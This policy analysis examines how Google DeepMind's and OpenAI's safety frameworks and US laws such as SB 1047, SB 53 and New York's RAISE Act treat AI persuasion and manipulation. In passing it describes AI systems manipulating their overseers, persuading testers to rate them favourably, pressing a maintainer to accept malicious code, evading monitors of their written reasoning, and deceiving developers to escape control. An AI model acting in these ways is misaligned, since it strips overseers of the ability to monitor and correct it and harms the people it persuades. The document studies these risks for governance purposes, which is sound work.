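### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its policy in September 2025, the same year that OpenAI dropped persuasion. The current edition, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dates from 17 April 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+*, found that it was still the newest more than five months later.

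The framework calls its capability thresholds "critical capability levels". A model reaches the level for manipulation if it has "manipulative capabilities sufficient to enable it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior". This ability must apply "in identified high stakes contexts over the course of interactions with the model" and be one "reasonably resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale". "Additional" is defined in a footnote as compared with a world without generative AI.

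Google DeepMind labels this level exploratory because research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage, and it warns that the level may change substantially. To set such levels, the company generally identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then sets each level at the minimum ability required. When it introduced the manipulation level, a representative told Axios that the company was still tracking the capability and had built a new set of tests for it (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

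The company gives more specific reasons for how well it would protect such a model against theft, which matters because a thief who has the model's files may be able to remove its safeguards. Google DeepMind recommends "Security Level 2+", which includes measures against dishonest employees and well-resourced criminals. It decided that stricter security would not justify the added burden on innovation, because manipulation does its damage relatively slowly and society can defend itself. A critic of regulating persuasion could make the same two points. But Google DeepMind recommends the same level for models that could help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks, so it evidently does not regard manipulation as a minor problem.

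The level applies only to misuse, where somebody uses the model to cause harm. A model that manipulated its own overseers would fall under the framework's part on misalignment, which concerns models that undermine human control. A chatbot that slowly made its users more credulous, without anyone intending it, would fit neither part well.

The April edition also introduced a lower level for biological and similar weapons, covering harm that is significant but not severe. It added no such level for manipulation, so a model that made romance scams much cheaper might do a lot of damage without reaching any level in the framework, although Google says that its other policies cover less severe risks. An alert threshold sits just below the critical level, but it is meant to warn that a model is getting close to severe harm.

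Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows how the company has applied the rule. The company adopts El-Sayed and colleagues' distinction between process harm and outcome harm but, unlike them, focuses on outcomes, because the framework is about capabilities.

Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical level. The model was more effective at manipulation than a baseline without generative AI, but it was not significantly better than earlier models and stayed below the alert threshold. Comparing new models with earlier ones can miss a gradual increase. If each model were only slightly more manipulative than the last, the total increase after several years could still be large. The framework avoids this problem by using a world without generative AI as its baseline.

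Google DeepMind now seems to take the assessment of manipulation seriously. The manipulation part of its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) is about 15 pages long, roughly twice the length of the cybersecurity part, and includes a section on testing by independent outsiders. However, the chapter on safeguards against misuse has sections on cybersecurity and weapons but none on manipulation. A rule that names a danger makes a company look for it, but the company may not build specific defences until it finds something.

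When Google decides whether to release a model that has reached the critical level, it may consider whether competitors already offer similar models with weaker protection, in which case its own release would add little risk. This is reasonable for a single company, but if every company reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard for all of them. A related kind of clause allows a company to proceed because its competitors may be releasing unsafe systems. At the July taskforce meeting, the AI Office insisted that companies use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances.

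Outsiders have few ways to check these judgements. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a frontierrisk review by a member of the research group GovAI, welcomes the new edition overall but criticises it for relying on internal judgement. The framework does not specify who can block a release or what happens when the company's own teams disagree.

### Which words a developer could apply

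In the election scenario, the code's term "large populations" is clear enough to cover two million voters, even though the code gives no minimum. "High-stakes decision-makers" is also workable, since a developer could list heads of government, generals and central bankers and settle borderline cases such as mayors later. Google DeepMind's "identified high stakes contexts" becomes precise once the company has identified them, but the company also decides which contexts to leave out.

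Google DeepMind's threshold applies "over the course of interactions with the model", which covers the consultancy's voters because they talk to the model themselves. If the consultancy had the model write leaflets or scripts for human callers instead, the voters would never interact with it, and a literal reader could conclude that the threshold did not apply. The European code avoids this gap because it says "particularly" through multi-turn interactions, which leaves room for other means.

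"Substantially" is much harder. In the scenario, 97% of the voters do not change their vote, so the average effect is small, but the election result still changes. The model is below Google DeepMind's threshold if "substantially" describes the change in a typical person, but may well be above it if the word describes the effect on the population. The framework does not specify which reading is right.

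"Severe scale" has a similar problem. The reviewer frontierrisk complains that the framework does not explain how to tell severe harm from significant harm in practice. The example given is weapons, where one can at least count deaths. It is even less clear how to measure the harm from a stolen election. Shevlane and colleagues gave figures for deaths and financial damage, but they too gave only a description for disruption of the political order.

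A developer could make these words usable by setting a numerical threshold. For instance, a model might cross it by changing the votes of two in every hundred people it talks to, when skilled human canvassers given the same time change one. Any such figure would be somewhat arbitrary, as speed limits are, but outsiders could check it and argue about it. Google's public framework contains no such figure for manipulation. As a signatory of the code, however, Google has to define a measurable tier for manipulation and give the AI Office access to the full framework.

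## The case for leaving persuasion off the list

OpenAI used to have a scale of persuasiveness with a description of each level, which Google's public framework still lacks. OpenAI dropped persuasion as a category in April 2025. It gave brief reasons, but there is a stronger case for the decision than the one it made.

### The four levels of 2023

In a 2023 statement for the UK AI Safety Summit, OpenAI said it planned to track persuasion alongside hacking, chemical and biological threats, and autonomy. That December, OpenAI (2023) published the first edition of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on abilities that could lead to catastrophe, with persuasion as one of four categories.

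The framework rated a model by the kind of human persuasion it could match. Strong persuasion, such as a long doorstep conversation or a polished podcast, is usually scarce because it takes a lot of work. A model can produce persuasion up to its own level with almost no work, so even a modest ability could matter.

| Level | What the model can match | OpenAI's reason for the level |
|---|---|---|
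| Low | A low-quality article | Such articles are already common and have little effect |
| Medium | A typical op-ed, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | Like hiring a large, cheap and moderately skilled workforce for campaigns or scams |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | It could dramatically affect elections |
| Critical | No human: the model could get almost anyone to act against their natural interest | It could help control states, extract secrets and interfere with democracy |

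OpenAI promised not to release a model that still rated High after safeguards, and not to continue developing one that still rated Critical.

The gap between Medium and High was very large. AI has since beaten champion debaters in experiments, which is well above the level of a conversation with a random person, but few people would call a champion debater a country-wide change agent. If OpenAI had someone like Martin Luther King in mind, its testers could not make the comparison, because King's influence depended on allies, timing and years of earned trust, which a tester cannot give a model in a laboratory. OpenAI described its levels as speculative.

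The category also included tests of deception and of social engineering, which means tricking people into handing over access or information.

### What OpenAI removed in 2025

The second edition, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has three "tracked categories": biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A capability now belongs on the list only if it creates a risk that meets five criteria:

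1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a way for the capability to cause severe harm.
2. Measurable: tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the capability could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. Net new: nobody could have caused the same outcome with the tools of 2021, at the same scale and cost.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to repair it.

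OpenAI gives three reasons for removing persuasion, all in a single paragraph. First, persuasion risks do not fit the criteria. Second, many of them need solutions from society as a whole, so the company supports C2PA, an industry group that develops labels showing where images and other media came from, and state bills on the same subject in Florida and California. Third, OpenAI already deals with persuasion by other means. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, prohibits using them to manipulate political views, and its staff investigate misuse such as influence operations. The accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), adds restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying to these measures.

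In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported for Fortune that OpenAI had stopped assessing the risk of persuasion before releasing a model. But the company still studies how persuasive its models are and how they affect users' emotional well-being.

OpenAI moved parts of the old persuasion category into other categories. Social engineering is now part of "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack without human direction. Deception is part of "undermining safeguards". OpenAI studies both of these "research categories" without setting thresholds for them. If a model rates High or Critical in a tracked category, OpenAI also requires a report on how it would stop a misaligned model from causing severe harm. So an agent like the one that pressed a software maintainer to accept malicious code would still concern OpenAI, but the framework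 no longer covers persuading voters, customers or the general public.

### The policies in force in December 2026

The 2025 edition still appears to be in force. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, OpenAI promised to revise it after the company's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and a new model, Astra, showed signs of reaching the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI has not published a replacement. Its *Path to Astra*, from September, still links to the 2025 edition, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, assesses the same three tracked categories.

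In May, OpenAI (2026) announced a separate policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, explaining how it complies with the law in California and Europe. The framework does list harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, and describes it as the strategic distortion of human behaviour. Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns, all aimed at the public. The European code also mentions high-stakes decision-makers, whom OpenAI's description leaves out.

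OpenAI's document has three tiers of risk each for hacking, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and is still in the early stages of working out how to assess it. The European code requires tiers for manipulation too, but the fuller version of the document that OpenAI gives the AI Office may contain them.

OpenAI's 2023 policy was unusual in covering persuasion. In April 2025, before Google DeepMind added its manipulation level, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the 2023 policy in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* for including a danger missing from similar frameworks at other labs, which would include Anthropic and Meta. Anthropic, unlike Meta, has signed the European code, so it has to assess manipulation in Europe even if its own policy doesn't list it.

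### Why a list might be better without persuasion

Much useful work involves persuasion. A teacher has to convince a pupil that an appealing answer is wrong, and a doctor may have to talk a frightened patient into finishing a course of treatment. A model that explained everything accurately but never convinced anyone would be bad at both jobs. It would also be unable to talk people out of conspiracy theories, something chatbots can do.

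Biology and hacking skills are useful too, but a company can separate their good and bad uses more easily. A model can refuse to explain how to make a pathogen more contagious, and hardly any ordinary user will notice. Refusing only the harmful requests for persuasion is much harder. A doctor and a swindler might both ask for a warm, reassuring message to a hesitant 70-year-old, and the two messages could be almost identical. If a company reacted to a high persuasion score by making its model less convincing, it would hinder the swindler, but the doctor's patients would lose out too.

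Persuasion, unlike a virus, also needs the cooperation of the person being persuaded. Someone who receives a persuasive message can wait a day, ask a friend or simply say no. If enough people make a bad decision anyway, courts, journalists and later elections can correct some of the damage. Regulating arguments like nerve gas would mean treating adults as unable to judge what they read.

Finally, a longer list could draw attention away from the worst dangers, because every entry needs experts, tests and meetings. OpenAI says it set a high bar for severe harm so that the most severe risks would get proportionate attention. Its experience in 2026 strengthens this argument. After the Hugging Face break-in and the first signs of Astra's hacking ability, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. It estimated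 that its new monitoring needed about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. By November, the company rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for hacking and High in both other categories, which gave its safety team good reason not to want a fourth.

An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn, also thought it reasonable to deal with malicious persuasion through OpenAI's terms of service. The researcher argued that the risk is hard to test for before release and more amorphous than the risk of a chemical attack or cyberattack.

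The argument from usefulness is a convincing reason not to make models less persuasive, but a much weaker reason not to test them. OpenAI writes that reducing risk does not generally require reducing capability. A company that found its model was extremely persuasive could leave the model unchanged and monitor its users more closely. The argument was stronger against the 2023 policy, under which OpenAI could not release a model whose risk rating remained High.

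The point about attention is reasonable, but testing for persuasion costs far less than securing a model that can break into well-protected systems. Google DeepMind tests for both persuasion and hacking ability. A company could run a small persuasion test on each major model and begin expensive work only if the results changed sharply.

Being able to refuse protects people less than it seems, because persuasion can also harm those who refuse. In the political consultancy example, voters who kept their original choice would still live under the government elected by the 3% who switched. People also become less able to refuse as models improve. OpenAI's old Critical level described a model that almost nobody could refuse.

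### What the critics said

Mowshowitz mainly objects that OpenAI treats persuasion as a mundane, reversible problem and assumes it will stay that way. He accepts that a company can reasonably leave out harms that people can deal with once they start. But persuasion may prevent people from dealing with it, because those who have been persuaded will not want to undo the result. In the extreme case, a model at the old Critical level could convince people, and perhaps other AI systems, that it was not at that level.

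Suppose a government relies on an AI adviser that has gradually convinced ministers to trust it more than their own officials. Nothing physical would stop the ministers from switching it off, but they would ask the adviser whether that was wise, or consult officials whom it had taught them to distrust. The damage would therefore be hard to reverse.

This argument concerns future models. The evidence from current ones is more reassuring, since corrections have undone the effect of chatbots that promoted conspiracy theories. But Mowshowitz argues that a company should measure a danger well before it becomes serious. Early measurement is especially important here because a model that could persuade anyone of anything might also persuade its testers to give it a good result.

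Mowshowitz agrees with OpenAI that some of the work on persuasion belongs elsewhere in the company or in society at large, but thinks OpenAI should not leave the High and Critical levels to others. The measures OpenAI mentions seem to support this view. A label showing that a video is fake might have helped the finance employee at Arup, but it would not help someone who already knows they are talking to an AI and trusts it anyway.

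Fortune's article is sometimes less critical of OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its framework than it might appear. Shyam Krishna, who leads AI policy research at RAND Europe, mostly described the change. He said that OpenAI might now address persuasion as an issue for society and regulators, or through its existing guidelines, and that the effects on politics remained to be seen. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was happy overall to see the framework updated. He accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" because it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose, not because it had removed persuasion.

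Two other people in the article criticised the decision. Oren Etzioni, founder of an organisation that offers tools against AI-manipulated content, called it a mistake to downgrade deception when models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several research institutes, said that OpenAI had ignored context, because persuasion might be "existentially dangerous" to children, people who know little about AI, or those living under authoritarian governments. Radsch identifies a weakness in the argument that people can refuse, since some people are much less able to refuse than others. But harm to individuals, however serious, is far below the level of harm that OpenAI's framework was designed to prevent.

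### Whether persuasion fails the criteria

OpenAI does not say which of its five criteria persuasion fails, and cites no experiment to show that it fails any of them. Mowshowitz concluded that the only technical explanation was the fifth, which requires harm to be instantaneous or irremediable. The wording also suggests the third, because the sentence that excludes persuasion refers to the definition of severe harm.

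That definition counts deaths, grave injuries and financial losses. A stolen election may cause none of these, at least at first. In 2023, OpenAI justified its High and Critical levels by the danger to elections and democracy, but its new definition does not count such harms in themselves. Persuasion could easily qualify under Shevlane and colleagues' definition of extreme harm, which includes political disruption. OpenAI's conclusion therefore depends heavily on which harms it chose to count.

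Even under the new definition, some persuasion risks seem to meet most of the criteria. If an AI adviser talked seven generals into a coup, the fighting could kill thousands of people, and the new ruler might control the courts and the army for decades. Such harm would be severe and hard to remedy. At least some of the risk is also new, because in 2021 no one could cheaply hold private conversations with millions of people.

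The second criterion is the best reason to exclude persuasion. A test can show how many volunteers changed their minds about a tax, but it is hard to estimate the probability of a coup from that result. OpenAI can test much more directly whether a model can break into a well-protected computer system.

But OpenAI created its research categories partly for dangers it cannot yet measure rigorously. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons there because nobody can study nuclear weapons fully without classified information. The categories also include abilities that cause no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against other risks. Persuasion fits both descriptions, since it is hard to measure and could help a model get past the people overseeing it. OpenAI's reasons might justify taking persuasion off the main list, but they do not explain why it isn't a research category.

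OpenAI was also more willing to count indirect harm when it considered self-improvement. Faster AI research does not kill anyone by itself, but OpenAI tracks it because rapid progress could produce new dangers faster than the company can identify and control them. A similar argument would apply to a model that made its overseers more likely to approve dangerous requests.

OpenAI may have written the criteria for reasons other than excluding persuasion. Any useful set of criteria will leave something out. OpenAI says that Meta's policy partly informed its own, and Mowshowitz traces the last criterion to Meta. But the criteria and the removal of persuasion appeared in the same document, so nobody outside the company can tell whether OpenAI chose the criteria or decided on the removal first.

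OpenAI's compliance document shows how much the definition matters. It sets a much lower bar for severe harm, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. Only one of the two documents lists manipulation, but this is not a contradiction, because OpenAI explains that they may define catastrophic risk differently. Still, a lawmaker who wants to protect elections learns little from persuasion's failure to meet a standard written mainly for deaths and economic losses.

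### Whether monitoring can replace testing

OpenAI argues in its compliance document that many manipulation risks "may be best addressed" by measures such as monitoring after release, rather than by testing models beforehand. An influence operation may use hundreds of accounts to push the same story, and each message may look harmless on its own. No test of the model alone could reveal that pattern. After release, investigators can also see how people are actually misusing a model, which testers have to guess in advance.

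However, investigators can usually see only what the model wrote, not what the reader did next. If OpenAI found the consultancy's conversations with two million voters, it could close the accounts, but the transcripts would not show whether 3% of the voters had changed their minds or none had. A test before release, in which some volunteers talk to the model and others do not, could at least provide an estimate. Without one, the company might not know how serious the problem was.

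Monitoring can also be too slow. If the consultancy began three weeks before the election and investigators needed a month to find it, they would close the accounts after the votes had been counted. Monitoring is more useful against a romance scam that runs for a year, because stopping it halfway still protects many victims.

Monitoring works only where the company can see what its model is doing. Anyone who stole a model, or downloaded one released to the public, could run it privately. Even on OpenAI's own servers, a campaign could ask for 40 leaflets in an ordinary-looking conversation and then print a million copies of each.

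A model that manipulates people on its own initiative may be even harder to catch than a human propagandist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests. This makes monitoring less reliable when the model itself is manipulating people. It does not weaken the case for using investigators against human propagandists, because investigators look for suspicious accounts and do not rely on those monitors.

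OpenAI uses both testing and monitoring to guard against hacking. It tested Astra before release, concluded that the model had reached the Critical level and strengthened its safeguards, including monitoring. A persuasion test could also show when to strengthen safeguards, even if it were too crude to show that a model was safe. If a new model changed twice as many minds in the test as the previous one, OpenAI could assign more investigators to political accounts before any campaign started using it.

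## How American laws cover persuasion without naming it

A company that takes persuasion off its own list still has to obey the law. American laws on the most capable models do not name persuasion or manipulation either, but they contain a criminal-conduct clause, which applies when a model does something that would be a crime if a human did it. If a model cheats people out of enough money, the clause can apply whether it used charm, forged documents or stolen passwords.

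California's lawmakers have written at least five versions of this clause since 2024. Some would have covered a good deal of persuasion, but the one that became law covers much less.

### Three versions of SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have made developers guard against severe harms before they trained a model and before they released it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) summarises the bill as it stood that March. Developers would have had to look for a "hazardous capability", one that would make certain harms significantly easier to cause. Besides weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, these harms included damage of $500 million or more from conduct by a model acting autonomously "that would be criminal if done by a human". The bill didn't limit this to particular crimes, so it would have covered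 fraud, blackmail and bribery that caused enough damage.

By June, the drafters had replaced hazardous capabilities with "critical harms" and added mass casualties to this part of the definition. They had also narrowed the range of crimes. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the model's conduct now had to amount to "a serious or violent felony". California's Penal Code lists these felonies, which include murder, robbery and arson but not ordinary fraud. Few crimes depend more on persuasion than investment scams, but a model that ran a giant one would no longer have met this part of the definition.

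Most crimes depend on what the offender knew or intended, and people disagree about whether a model can intend anything. In the June text, the drafters did solve this problem by asking what crime the conduct would be if a human did it "with the requisite mental state". A developer could assume that mental state and look only at what the model did.

In August, the California Legislature passed a version of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that was broader again. It covered any crime in the Penal Code that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, which restored coverage of fraud. The model had to act with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and its conduct had to result in death, great bodily injury, or property damage or loss.

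The August text also covered "the solicitation or aiding and abetting of such a crime". Soliciting a crime means asking or urging someone else to commit it, so this was the closest any version came to covering persuasion itself. If a model had talked an engineer into sabotaging a chemical plant, the urging alone could have satisfied the clause.

All three versions ended with a catch-all, which in August covered "other grave harms to public safety and security" that were as severe as those listed. The case of the ten generals in the earlier coup example might have come under it even if nobody could agree which crime the AI adviser had committed. But a developer would have had to guess what else the phrase included.

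SB 1047 would also have had stronger consequences than anything California has passed since. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on evidence of how AI systems were developing.

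### How SB 53 became narrower

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, and Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out their recommendations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis from that July, shows that the bill still listed dangerous capabilities. One was the capacity to commit, with limited human intervention, "extortion, theft, including theft by deception, or a serious or violent felony". The drafters had evidently noticed that the lists of serious and violent felonies would not cover most fraud. They had dropped the catch-all and the words about soliciting a crime.

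Lawmakers shortened the list again before the final vote. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes the result in a second analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), dated 11 September. The table compares the five versions.

| Version | How independently the model must act | Crimes that count | Catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, March 2024 | Autonomously | Any | Yes |
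| SB 1047, June 2024 | Autonomously | Serious or violent felonies | Yes |
| SB 1047, August 2024 | With limited human oversight, intervention or supervision | Any in the Penal Code that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, and soliciting or aiding one | Yes |
| SB 53, July 2025 | With limited human intervention | Extortion, theft (including by deception), serious or violent felonies | No |
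| SB 53, September 2025 | With no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision | Murder, assault, extortion, theft (including by false pretense) | No |

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025).

### What the enacted clause requires

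The enacted text, reproduced in the legal database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), puts the criminal-conduct clause inside the definition of catastrophic risk. That definition requires several conditions to be met together.

The risk must be that a model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, though the model need not be the only cause. Lawmakers lowered the number of people from 100 in July, one of the few changes that broadened the law. They also excluded falls in share value, so if a model spread a false rumour that cut a company's stock market value by $5 billion, that loss would not count.

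The harm must also come from "a single incident". The July wording, "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", would plausibly have let a developer or a court add up the losses from one long campaign of fraud. About 40 frauds the size of the one at Arup would exceed $1 billion. Under the enacted wording, a developer could argue that they were separate incidents, each far below that amount.

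The autonomy condition has become much stricter since 2024. The model must now act with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". This condition applies to cyberattacks and the four listed crimes, but not to weapons. SB 53 therefore covers a model that gives a terrorist expert help with a biological weapon on request, but its crime clause does not cover a model that writes a scammer's messages under the scammer's direction. The law does not define "meaningful", so a criminal who started a thousand chatbots and checked the proceeds once a week would be a borderline case.

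Of the four crimes, murder and assault concern physical harm. Extortion means getting property through force or threats, which is closer to coercion than to persuasion. The fourth, theft by false pretense, means knowingly telling a lie that leads the owner to hand over property. It is the only form of manipulation the clause mentions, and it does not cover lies told to win votes or loyalty.

SB 53 omits the June 2024 wording about "the requisite mental state." This could matter for fraud because an honest mistake is not theft. If a model invented a fund's record without anything like knowledge that the record was false, a developer could argue that a human who made the same mistake would be innocent. Researchers such as El-Sayed and colleagues left intent out of their working definition of manipulation to avoid this sort of argument, but a rule that borrows from criminal law brings it back.

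The loss of the words on soliciting and aiding a crime may matter less than it seems. California's Penal Code already treats a person who advises and encourages a crime as guilty of that crime if somebody then commits it. A court could therefore decide that talking a person into murder "would constitute the crime of murder". If the person refused, the model's conduct would amount only to solicitation, which is not on the list, but nobody would have died, so the threshold for harm would not be met either. The shorter list of crimes makes a bigger difference, because under SB 1047 a developer would also have had to consider a model that talked people into arson or bribery.

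SB 53 also excludes information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere. This exclusion makes most sense for weapons, since instructions in a library book are no more dangerous when a chatbot repeats them. It fits persuasion less well, because the danger of a manipulative sales pitch comes from how the model selects and presents facts to a particular person, which people could not find elsewhere. A developer might still try to apply the exclusion, because such a pitch can consist entirely of public facts.

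### What developers have to do about it

SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework explaining how they set and assess capability thresholds for what the law defines as catastrophic risks, how they reduce those risks, and how they use outside testers. The law does not ban models that pose such risks, but developers must follow their own framework and publish a summary of their assessments with each new model. Lawmakers cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

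The September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection calls this "a very light-touch approach" and notes that the bill sets no particular standards for what companies disclose. One company could conclude that a model would need exceptional persuasive skill to steal $1 billion by deception, and comply by testing for that skill. Another could decide that banks would stop any such theft, and comply without testing persuasion at all. Under the European code, the second company would still have to write scenarios for manipulation and define measurable tiers of risk.

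Even so, implicit coverage has some legal effect. SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. If a company's staff found that a model could run enormous frauds unaided, the company could not tell the public otherwise. The law also protects employees responsible for safety who report such a danger to the authorities.

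### Evading control and deceiving the developer

SB 53 could reach persuasion in two other ways. One is the last item in the definition of catastrophic risk, a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". This item doesn't require a crime or autonomous action by the model, though the risk must still be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in losses. A model might evade control by breaking out of a computer system or by talking an employee into giving it access. It is less clear whether the item covers a model that openly convinces its developer to leave it running. The developer could still switch it off, so a lawyer could argue that the model had not evaded control.

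The other is the law's definition of a "critical safety incident", which developers must report to California's Office of Emergency Services. The definition covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Lawmakers added this last requirement after July.

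The developer must report such an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This duty applies to every developer that trains a model above the law's computing threshold, whatever its revenue.

This part of SB 53 comes closest to naming manipulation, but it protects only the developer. A model that lied to voters, customers or the maintainer of somebody else's software would not trigger it. It also applies only after the model has deceived someone, so it does not require a company to test in advance how well its models can mislead staff. The framework that large developers publish partly fills this gap, because it must explain how they manage the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight.

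### New York and Congress

The New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, which contains the final text of the state's RAISE Act, defines catastrophic risk almost word for word as California does, with the same numbers, autonomy condition and four crimes. New York's penal law uses "larceny" for most of what California calls theft, so judges there may have to decide what the borrowed phrase "theft by false pretense" covers.

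Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

New York's law is stricter than SB 53 in other respects. Developers will have 72 hours rather than 15 days to report a critical safety incident, starting when they establish or have good reason to believe that one has occurred. Repeated violations can cost up to $3 million each. A new state office will be able to make rules, which could in time give developers more guidance on which risks to assess. But the office could not easily turn a list of four crimes into a rule about persuasion.

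In July 2026, members of Congress from both parties introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives, which would bring nearly the same clause into federal law. The bill changes a few words, such as dropping "supervision" from the autonomy condition, but keeps the four crimes and the duty to report a model that deceives its developer. The largest companies would need assessments by licensed outside organisations, which would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Because the bill defines that risk with the same clause, the assessors would have no more reason than a Californian developer to study persuasion that did not end in one of the four crimes.

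LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Senators were meanwhile negotiating a different approach. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that their draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A duty of care might cover persuasion more flexibly, since a court could ask whether the developer had been careless instead of which crime the model had committed. None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026.

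States are still legislating too. In 2026, Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315, a bill on the largest models, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In the same article, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project criticises an earlier federal draft by two of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors for replacing "a state floor with a federal ceiling". If a federal law used California's clause and overrode state laws, states might be unable to name manipulation in their own laws later.

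### The reasons on record

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund who worked on SB 1047, is the only person who helped draft these laws to have given a clear account of where the categories came from. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast in August 2024 that the bill was meant to pick up where President Biden's executive order on AI had left off. It adopted the order's three categories of risk: weapons of mass destruction, severe cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and AI systems that cause havoc autonomously and evade human control.

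Calvin did not mention persuasion when describing these categories. The October 2023 executive order's definition of the most capable models refers to deception only as a means of evading human control. SB 53 mentions a model's deceptive techniques in much the same role.

The drafters of SB 1047 probably left persuasion out deliberately. The California Senate Judiciary Committee began its analysis of the bill by noting that people had used AI to spread misinformation and "subvert democracy". The Assembly committee opened its analysis with a letter in which current and former employees of AI companies named "manipulation and misinformation" among the serious risks. Lawmakers who read either document knew that some people considered persuasion dangerous. Neither passage explains why the bill did not name it.

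The record is clearer on why the clause shrank. The September analysis of SB 53 lists how lawmakers had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", including by "narrowing and refining various definitions". The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and other industry groups wanted changes, while Anthropic supported it. The list does not give a separate reason for cutting the number of crimes. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presents the law as protecting the public while letting the industry keep innovating, which fits a short list of crimes but does not explain why lawmakers chose these four.

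New York used the same words for political reasons. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act or replace its whole text with California's law. The bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, then negotiated a compromise that used much of the Californian text. The version the legislature first passed was closer to the final SB 1047 and included soliciting or aiding a crime.

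The sponsors of the federal bill also wanted uniformity. They say in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office, that a national standard would prevent a patchwork of state regulations. So the presence of the same four crimes in two state laws and a federal bill does not mean that three sets of lawmakers each studied persuasion and decided to leave it out.

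### The case that the drafters did not make

Some arguments for covering persuasion implicitly are better than the ones on record, but they are inferred from the wording of the laws. No drafter is known to have given them as reasons for leaving persuasion out.

Crimes already have definitions, and courts have decided cases about theft by false pretense for centuries. Lawyers therefore know roughly what counts as a lie, what counts as relying on it, and what is mere boasting. But the European code relies on the word "distortion", which it does not define. A Californian company can ask its lawyers whether a sales pitch would be theft and expect a fairly good answer. The clause is less clear where it departs from ordinary criminal law, as with "meaningful" oversight and the intentions of a machine.

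The state also doesn't have to decide how persuasive is too persuasive, because SB 53 measures harm in deaths, injuries and dollars, which are much easier to count than changes of mind. This leaves the problem to companies, which still have to define thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. A company that takes fraud seriously has to estimate how persuasive a model must be to steal $1 billion, which is hard to measure before release.

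Another advantage is that the clause applies whatever the method. Real frauds mix lies, fake video and stolen passwords, and nobody has to work out how much of the damage came from persuasion. The clause will also still apply if models find ways of influencing people that no psychologist has described. But it covers only four crimes, and a model that used the same skill to mislead voters would not be committing any of them, however well it worked.

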